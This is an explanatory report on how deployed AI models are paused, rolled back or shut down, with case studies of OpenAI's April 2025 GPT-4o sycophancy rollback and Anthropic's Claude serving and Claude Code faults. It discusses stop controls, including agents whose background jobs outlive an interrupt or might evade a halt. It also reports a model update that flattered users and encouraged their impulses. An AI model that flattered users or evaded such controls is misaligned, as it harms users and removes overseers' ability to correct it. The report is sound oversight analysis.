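# Pausing a deployed AI model: who has the authority, how it is done, and what happens to work in progress

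## What can be stopped, at what level, and by whom

A deployed AI model is a trained model that a company runs as a service. Many businesses may send it requests at once, and some of the software it drives will be partway through a job, such as editing a code base or paying out refunds. A person or an authority may decide to stop the model because a new version is faulty, the model is doing damage, or the law requires it. A *pause* is a stop meant to be temporary. A *shutdown* ends all service with no promise to restore it. A *rollback* replaces the current version of a model, or of the software around it, with an earlier one. All three are *deployment corrections*, which are measures that restrict, change or withdraw a model already in use, including blocking a single user.

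Powerful AI systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, so no single switch turns them off. The effect of a stop depends on which part of the deployment it acts on.

### The parts of a deployment

The lowest level is the *weights*, the numbers that training produces. They are files that anyone who holds them can copy. Inference servers load the weights and perform *inference*, running the trained model to produce output. The developer runs some of these servers, and cloud companies often run others.

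Customers request a model by name, and the kind of name affects who can move them off a faulty version. A *pinned version* is a fixed version that the customer specifies. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. OpenAI offers an alias for its current chat model, and its *Changelog* (2026) records four releases or updates of that model between early May and early August 2026. A provider can roll back everyone on an alias by pointing it to the older version. Customers on a pinned version don't receive a bad update, but they also don't receive the fix until they change the name in their own software.

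Pinning a model name keeps the weights behind it constant, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can still change, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide to the company's Claude models. A fault in any of these can reach customers even though their model's weights have not changed.

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps and acts on outside systems through tools. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted service separates the harness from the session and the sandbox. The session is a log of everything that has happened in one piece of work. The sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent runs code. Access tokens for outside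 services sit in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach, and a go-between program fetches them when the agent calls a tool. Anthropic's first design kept all of this in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Now a new harness can read the log and continue from the last recorded event.

That separation helps recovery but complicates stopping. If someone destroys only the sandbox, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, the model may retry, and the system can build a new sandbox.

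### Seven levels of a stop

| Level | What the stop does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Refuses or cuts off one output or tool call | The session, which can try again |
| One session | Interrupts one piece of an agent's work | Other sessions, stored credentials, sometimes background jobs |
| One agent | Halts all its sessions and blocks its credentials | The customer's other agents |
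| One customer account | Refuses every request from that customer | All other customers, and the customer's own software |
| One feature | Turns off a tool or a capability, for everyone or in one region | The model, for every other use |
| One model version | Withdraws or replaces that version | Other versions, and copies on hosts that have not yet acted |
| The whole model | Ends inference on every server under control | Harnesses, tools and credentials, which another model could use |

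Interrupting a session may not stop all of its work. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists an interrupt command that halts an agent mid-task, and in a session with several agents, the programmer can aim it at one named thread or at all of them. But Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that an interrupt does not end an open "workflow run", a job that can continue while the session shows as idle. It advises programmers to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or to wait. Archiving the session might end the run or might fail with an error. Asking the agent is reasonable when it is working properly, but questionable when the agent is the problem.

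Deleting the session permanently removes its log, its sandbox and the files it produced, which destroys evidence. It leaves the credential vaults, the memory stores and the agent's definition in place, so anyone with access could start the same agent again immediately. For an agent that may be compromised, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, instead recommends revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues, and taking a snapshot of the sandbox for investigators.

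Cutting credentials has the advantage of working from outside the agent. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that does this. According to Axios, an operator can halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's claim, not a test result. Stopping an agent at any level doesn't undo actions that outside systems have already accepted, so it may leave a task half done.

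*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations responded to real incidents, has a separate category for stops that apply only to a feature or a region. Its examples include halting a deployment in one country and confining a system to lower-risk sectors.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an off-switch for the upper levels with four steps: limit the rate of requests, suspend a customer, withdraw a model version, and terminate the platform. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document part of it. But much of what they publish on withdrawing a version concerns planned retirement, a deliberately slow procedure that gives customers notice and time to move. It gives little indication of how fast the same company could withdraw a version in an emergency.

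### The framework of 2023

The idea of a graduated set of corrections for advanced models goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their starting point was that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others appear only later, when users find new ways to extend a model. They drew many of the individual measures from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues and sorted them into five groups:

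1. **User limits.** Block particular users, or admit only those on an approved list.
2. **Frequency limits.** Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, end users or applications.
3. **Capability limits.** Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can handle at once, restrict customers' further training of the model, or reduce an agent's autonomy.
4. **Use-case limits.** Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
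5. **Shutdown.** Pull the model from the market, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves.

A developer can combine these. The approved list is probably the most useful for a pause, because it lets a developer cut off the general public while an emergency service keeps its access. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, later included a similar graduated list.

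Most of the paper's practical advice is about preparation. Developers should model threats and decide in advance what evidence would trigger a response. In one example, a developer finds evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model. Safety-critical customers also need a fallback agreed in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. The paper recommends that contracts require such plans and state that the developer may impose corrections.

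O'Brien and colleagues want the response plan to name the people with authority, including a chain of command for when the top executives are unavailable. They point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line trigger a halt in production. They also favour automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Triggers that are too sensitive cause false alarms, which interrupt customers and teach staff to ignore alerts, so they propose a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They expressly leave out of scope how to divide authority between people.

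Restarting a model requires separate authorisation. The paper calls for extensive tests before a model returns to service, ideally with outside auditors. It also suggests exceptions in service contracts, so that a minimum-uptime guarantee does not pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model early.

Even a company with all this in place may hesitate to withdraw a model. A withdrawal breaks customers' products, loses revenue during the outage and may send customers to a competitor for good. It also creates legal risk if the contract does not allow for it. The competitor, meanwhile, may keep a similar model running, in which case the cautious firm loses business and the danger remains. The paper predicted that this would get worse as more products came to rely on each model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days,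 but almost nobody had built anything on either, so these cases are weak evidence about a model that thousands of businesses use.

The preparation still looks incomplete. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published almost three years later, finds that existing incident-response models do not fit the risks specific to frontier AI. It calls for tested playbooks that cover, among other things, when to revoke access and when to roll back a version.

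### Who can reach what

The **user** can stop the least, usually one session, and only if the product offers a way to do it. In the workplace chat program Slack, for example, users see a stop button beside a working agent only if the app's builder has signed up to receive the stop event, according to Slack's developer guidance.

A *deployer* is a business that builds the model into its own product or work. Deployers control the tools and the credentials, and often the harness. They are therefore best placed to act against a runaway agent, since they can cut off its access to a database or bank account. OpenAI also lets them control which models and hosted tools their projects may use, and since July 2026 it has offered a hard spending limit that blocks further requests once a project reaches it. A deployer can stop using a model but cannot change it or stop it for anyone else.

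The **cloud host** runs the servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from several developers through its Bedrock service. Its powers there include suspending a customer's access to one model or to the whole service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A host can also switch a model off altogether if its contracts allow, but O'Brien and colleagues note that only the developer can remove a particular capability and leave the rest.

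The **developer** has the most technical control. It can change the weights, the classifiers and the aliases, and it can suspend customers or withdraw the model from its own service. It has less control when another company hosts the model. AWS keeps the models on Bedrock in dedicated accounts, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the developers cannot access them. A developer presumably has to ask AWS to stop a model there. AWS also does not pass customers' inputs and outputs to the developer, so AWS or a customer will have to notice any fault that appears only in Bedrock traffic.

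A government normally has to order a company to pause a model, so it can stop only what that company can stop. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, argues that this authority applies fully only to vendor-hosted models whose weights stay private. Models run from abroad are much harder to control and may require sanctions or other international remedies.

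### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Once weights have been published or stolen, the measures in the 2023 framework no longer work on those copies, because each measure depends on controlling access. Anyone who has the files can run the model on a private machine. Requests then never pass through the developer's servers, so there is no account to suspend and no alias to redirect. Deleting the download page does not disable existing copies.

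O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude open models from their framework. Ansari adds that models running on consumers' own machines have no shared point for monitoring, and that a capable adversary can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards.

Running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and most people rent it. A cloud host can therefore still shut down a harmful service built on open weights once investigators have traced it to that host, much as hosts take down illegal websites. This ends one deployment, but the weights stay in circulation. Maldonado concludes that the time to intervene on open models is before publication. That seems right, though it relies heavily on testing that the 2023 framework assumed would sometimes fail.

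### Four intervals

Stopping a model takes time. *Detection time* runs from the start of the fault until someone notices it. *Decision time* runs from then until someone orders the stop, *execution time* from the order until it takes effect, and *restoration time* from then until normal service returns. *SoK* recommends a slightly different record for security incidents, with detection, containment, eradication and recovery on the timeline and decisions in a separate log. Including decisions on the timeline helps when studying authority.

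In an invented case, an online shop's agent starts paying two wrong refunds a minute at 9:00. A clerk notices at 9:40 but lacks the power to stop the agent. The manager who has that power is in a meeting and gives the order at 10:10. Staff interrupt the session, find that a background job is still paying refunds, and revoke the agent's credentials at 10:25. They repair the fault and restore service at 14:25. Detection took 40 minutes, the decision 30, execution 15 and restoration 240, a total of 5 hours and 25 minutes.

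The first three intervals total 85 minutes, and at two wrong refunds a minute the agent issued 170. The fourth is the four hours without the agent that resulted from the stop. An off-switch that worked instantly would have prevented 30 of the wrong refunds. Letting the clerk order the stop on the spot would have prevented 60 and required no technical changes, though it would have carried some risk of needless stops.

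Faults can worsen suddenly. In one hypothetical incident described by O'Brien and colleagues, the share of bad responses rises from about 15% to 30% within an hour in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off most users. The leader of the security team on duty then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive or the head of security, because the playbook allows it.

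## The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its ChatGPT assistant. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the case is more informative about withdrawing a widely used model than the cases of Tay or Galactica.

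OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the results for two days, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days from the first affected user to the last. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

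### The decision to launch

To make an update like this, OpenAI tests several changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and a new reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's answers during training, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

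Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skill and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test was unlikely to catch the fault if it came partly from training on user approval.

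The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a more specific warning. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The difference matters because people deciding on a launch can dismiss vague unease more easily than a specific fault.

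OpenAI launched on the strength of the user results and later described this as the wrong call.

Some of the safety evaluations could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. Its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The expert testers could therefore raise concerns but apparently could not block the update themselves. Whoever made the launch decision could have blocked it, but neither account identifies that person or group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure for the product team.

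An Andon cord rule like Toyota's would have let the Model Behavior team hold the update for a few days. The delay would have affected users very little, since they already had a working model. After the launch, stopping the update meant replacing the model for everyone.

### From complaint to order

Users complained almost at once. By Saturday, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) was quoting chief executive Sam Altman, who admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to return to the previous version.

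How long detection took depends on whose observations count. Some testers noticed something before the launch, Altman did within about a day after it, and OpenAI says it recognized the problem on Sunday. If the testers' observations count, there was no detection delay, and nearly all the time before the order was spent deciding what to do. I'm inclined to count them if the Times account of the Slack channel is accurate.

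### The system prompt as a first measure

A *system prompt* is a set of written instructions that the provider's software places before each conversation. The provider can edit it without unloading the model or stopping the servers, and new requests can pick up the change within minutes. The provider can undo the change just as quickly.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the old and new prompts after someone extracted both from ChatGPT. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

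An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, publicly blamed the original system prompt and called the new one an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. A prompt fix can help even when the people applying it have misdiagnosed the problem, but it can also lead them to believe they have found the cause.

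OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, acknowledges that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than further training. The instructions compete with habits the model learned in training. They can also overcorrect. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. The models tended to give in, but when instructed to put accuracy first, they became cold and dismissive.

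The change to ChatGPT's prompt presumably did nothing for deployers that use OpenAI's API, because they can write their own instructions. Those using the alias that followed ChatGPT's latest model had to wait for the weights to change. Customers on pinned versions needed neither fix.

### Replacing the weights

A heavily used model sits in the memory of many machines at once. A *server group* here means a set of machines that together hold one working copy. OpenAI gave one reason for the 24 hours, which was to manage stability and avoid introducing new problems, and did not describe the procedure. The usual method, when there is little spare hardware, goes roughly like this:

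1. Stop sending new requests to a few server groups, and let them finish the replies they have started. This is called draining.
2. Remove the new weights and load the old ones from storage.
3. Send trial requests to check that each group works and runs the right version.
4. Return the groups to traffic and watch for problems.
5. Repeat with the next few groups.

*Rollouts*, a guide from llm-d, an open-source project for serving language models, explains that draining is necessary because a reply in progress cannot move to another server. If operators cut a group off abruptly, its users' replies fail.

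Starting a large model takes minutes. In *InstantInfer* (2026), Yuan, He and colleagues measured start-up times of around 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion parameters (individual weights), 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Much of this time is spent on steps other than loading the model's weights. In one test in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a small model took 74.3 seconds to start, and only 6.9 of those were spent reading the weights. The rest went on starting programs, compiling code for the processors and setting aside memory.

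The rollback takes hours because it is done in batches. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 server groups, restores the earlier version on 50 at a time and needs 20 minutes for each batch. The 20 batches take 6 hours 40 minutes, not counting any pauses for checks. After 3 hours 20 minutes, half the groups are still running the faulty version, so two users who ask the same question may get different models.

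The company could replace 200 groups at a time and finish in 1 hour 40 minutes, but a fifth of its capacity would be out of service throughout. If start-up takes 5 of the 20 minutes, eliminating it would save only 1 hour 40 minutes over 20 batches. Checks can affect the total far more, since 50 minutes of monitoring after every batch would bring it to 23 hours 20 minutes. That is close to OpenAI's figure, but I chose the numbers, so the match is not evidence of what OpenAI did.

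Cloud companies automate a version of this. In AWS's *Use rolling deployments*, the customer chooses a batch size between 5% and 50% of the fleet. The system adds new machines, moves traffic to them and waits through a monitoring period before removing a batch of old ones. If an alarm goes off during monitoring, the system returns traffic to the old version, in batches or all at once. This safeguard works best while many of the old machines are still running. OpenAI completed its rollout on Friday and recognised the fault on Sunday, so it had probably missed the chance for an easy reversal.

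A provider can keep that chance open by running two complete fleets, one on each version, and switching traffic between them. llm-d's guide describes rollback under this arrangement as instant, but paying for both fleets is very expensive for a model with hundreds of millions of users. The provider also has to decide how long to keep the old fleet, and the guide advises keeping it until the new version meets its targets for errors and response times. The GPT-4o update might well have met both targets on its first day, because a flattering reply counts as a successful request.

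### Who got the old version back, and what it was like

OpenAI rolled back the update for free users first. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduced in full a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Altman wrote that the rollback had begun the night before, was complete for free users, and would reach paid users "hopefully later today". The older version was running for everyone by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI did not explain the order, which left paying customers with the faulty version for longer but meant that any new fault in the rollback would have reached free users first.

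An ordinary chat has little work in progress to lose, because once a reply has finished, another version of the model can write the next one from the same conversation. The rollback could not take back advice that people had already received.

The rollback also did not fully remove the fault. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was among the "last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They don't tie those cases to the April update, and some of the trouble began before it, but they describe ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users through that spring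 and summer, well after the rollback. Restoring the previous version took about a day, but it took months to get a default model without the problem.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would have more users test updates, sometimes in an opt-in "alpha" phase, give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and explain even subtle updates more fully, including their known limitations.

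OpenAI had the sycophancy tests in place for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. OpenAI also gave users a choice of personalities, as it had promised.

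OpenAI's record of giving notice of model changes is mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* now list small changes of tone and even a change to a system prompt. But on 10 January 2026 the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered, and accidentally reduced another setting. The notes list both changes only in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. Few entries for incremental updates list known limitations. None up to August 2026 mentions an opt-in alpha phase, though OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases".

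According to the same notes, OpenAI also rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, whereas in April the company had no comparable metric for sycophancy.

The promise about blocking launches is the hardest to check from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, describes one relevant case. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. Tests with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

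As in April 2025, reassuring results from live use outweighed a warning from another kind of test. But the live tests in 2026 checked for harmful replies rather than whether users were pleased, and OpenAI disclosed the conflicting results on the day of release. The decision may have been right. The report has a score for emotional reliance but no separate score for sycophancy, and it does not identify who approved the model's behaviour or who could have refused approval.

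## The Claude quality faults of 2025 and 2026, and rollback across many customers

OpenAI could fix its April 2025 fault by replacing the model's weights, because the fault came from training. Anthropic has twice had a drop in quality that the weights did not cause. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the software that serves its Claude models. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, its coding agent, so restoring an older model would not have fixed the faults in either case.

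### Serving faults in August and September 2025

At 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025, a rollout of new inference software began to degrade some of Claude Opus 4.1's replies. Users got weaker answers, malformed text and failed tool calls. The fault ended at 02:00 on 28 August, having lasted 56.5 hours by the count in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Anthropic rolled back the inference software for that model without changing the weights. According to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic told customers on 29 August, more than a day after the fault had ended. By then it had found the same fault in the older Opus 4 and was still rolling that model back.

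Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three overlapping faults. One is probably the 56.5-hour fault, because both began on the same day and affected the same two Opus models.

The earliest fault was a routing error. On 5 August the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version, which could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, misrouted many more. The misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On other companies' clouds, it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and was less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

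The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. An agent sends many requests in a working day, so even a low failure rate soon affects many users. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of failing, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure. The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky". Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad replies in a row and others got none.

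Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of the company's own platforms and Google Cloud until 16 September, or all of Bedrock until 18 September. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed the fault as resolved on 9 September. A customer who had paused an agent and relied on that page could have restarted it while some servers still used the old routing.

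The other two faults came from changes made on 25 and 26 August, and neither affected the outside cloud platforms. One was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained obvious syntax errors. This fault matches the 56.5 hours. For Sonnet 4, it lasted until Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

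The last fault was in the choice of each next token. The software ranks the possible tokens by probability, and a full ranking is slow because the probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024, written for what looked like a different problem, had been hiding the fault. Engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause, so on 26 August they deployed a rewrite that removed the workaround. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

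### Why Anthropic struggled to isolate them

The faults overlapped, and each had different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Some users saw nothing wrong while others complained of several unrelated problems. Complaints that a model has got worse also often turn out to be unfounded, which is partly why Willison thought the August notice notable.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss them. Anthropic had also relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback, which were often the examples the engineers needed. The token-ranking bug could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were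 on.

Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its own recent changes, which was the problem most relevant to rollback. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. A shared log of every change to the router, the servers and the sampling code would at least have given investigators a list of that day's changes to check.

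Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the live systems, and better debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) and objected that the plan was simply to rely more heavily on evaluations.

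### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began to increase in early March 2026. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes. All three affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). Deployers that called the models through the API with their own harness were unaffected.

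Claude Code lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it acts. On 4 March, Anthropic changed the default from "high" to "medium" because some users had found that the model occasionally thought for so long at "high" that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which it judged a good trade. Users soon disagreed. The company first tried startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on the default, and it restored the higher setting on 7 April, after 34 days. Anthropic spent much of that time deciding what to do, because it knew what it had changed and users could already switch back themselves.

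From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic decided to clear most of it once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because each shortened history no longer matched the cached copy.

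The change passed code reviews by people and machines, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which doesn't happen in a short test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Users often left sessions idle that long. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account of the faults, counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones.

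On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and, because the model was wordy, added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Detecting the fault took nearly all of the four days before Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

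Customers were already frustrated when the explanation came. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. In InfoQ (2026), one user asked to be told whenever a system prompt changes. Another worried about automated workflows, pointing out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly and can correct it. That concern seems fair, since there may be nobody to notice that an agent running overnight has become forgetful.

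Anthropic has since promised to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public. It will also gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence, watching for problems during a "soak period" before going further. These steps are well suited to the failures of 2026, but they would have helped less with the first change, because Anthropic had measured that loss and accepted it.

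### Finding the layer that changed

| Fault | Layer that changed | Dates | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Router | 5 August to 4 September 2025, with the fix complete on 18 September | Corrected routing rules |
| Stray characters and broken code | Settings on TPU servers | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Rollback of the settings |
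| Most likely token dropped | Sampling code | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Rollback, then an exact method |
| Less reasoning | Default in the harness | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Return to the old default |
| Lost reasoning | Session handling in the harness | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Repaired version of the program |
| Replies cut too short | System prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Removal of the instruction |

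Going back to an older model could have seemed like a fix without solving the problem. On 26 August 2025, a customer unhappy with Opus 4.1 might reasonably have switched to Opus 4, but the same server fault was degrading both models. In early April 2026, replacing the model weights behind Claude Code would not have helped, because the program was discarding the reasoning of whichever model it called.

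An engineer can look for the faulty layer by changing one part at a time, for example by sending a saved request to two kinds of chip, sending it straight to the model without the harness, or running last week's harness with this week's model. This is slow when the fault appears only occasionally. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, an engineer needs about 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and must then recognise the bad reply.

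In 2026 Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API and inference software were working properly, which left the harness as the remaining possible source of the faults. The continuous checks it had promised in 2025 may have helped, though Anthropic does not say so.

A company can roll back a change before it understands the defect, as long as it knows which change to reverse. Anthropic never reproduced the token-ranking bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back that model's sampling code as a precaution. When a fault may be doing damage, it makes sense to reverse the suspect change first and investigate afterward. This works less well when one release bundles many changes, because reversing the release also removes its fixes.

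### Moving customers back

Once the provider knows what to reverse, it still has to roll back the change for everyone who received it, and replacing weights on the servers is only part of that work.

Undated model names on Anthropic's API used to be aliases. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, as it stood in 2025, the company usually moved an alias to a new version within a week of release and advised customers to pin a dated version in production. Since the 4.6 generation, which began in February 2026, each undated name has referred to one fixed version, and Anthropic ships any updated weights under a new name.

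If a recent Claude model had a dangerous flaw in its weights, Anthropic would therefore have no alias to redirect to another model. It could ask every API customer to change the model name in their requests, withdraw the version and let those requests fail, or break its own rule and serve different weights under the same name. The problem is smaller in Anthropic's own apps, where its software controls which models are available.

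OpenAI still has aliases, and customers do not always know which model an alias will point to. OpenAI plans to shut down the dated version of GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. A customer asked in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether the undated alias would still work after that date and which model it would point to.

A provider that serves one model on several clouds has to complete the same rollback on each one, as happened with the routing fix, which took two weeks. It also has to test the older software on each type of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's processors and TPUs, and the stray characters of August 2025 came only from the TPU servers. Two customers using the same pinned version could therefore get different results because their requests ran on different hardware.

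Claude Code runs on the customer's machine. Anthropic fixed the lost-reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 and removed the length limit in version 2.1.116, but such fixes take effect on a machine only when a person or an automatic updater installs them. If a company had built a standard machine image on 2 April and turned off updates, its agents would have kept losing their reasoning after the 10 April fix. A company that froze its image on 20 March would never have had the bug. The dates in Anthropic's account are therefore release dates, and the last affected customer may have recovered much later. A provider can shorten this delay by having the program check a setting on the provider's server before using a new feature. The provider can then change that setting to turn the feature off on every connected machine.

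Anthropic begins adjusting Claude Code for a new model weeks before the release, and deployers similarly rewrite their own prompts. If the provider then restores the old weights, the old model receives instructions written for its successor. Anthropic wrote the April 2026 length limit with Opus 4.7 in mind, but the limit also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It hurt both Opus models equally, so the mismatch did not cause the harm, but it shows how easily a prompt for one model can reach others. Anthropic now tells its developers to restrict such changes to the model they target. Keeping each prompt with its model version also lets a rollback restore both together.

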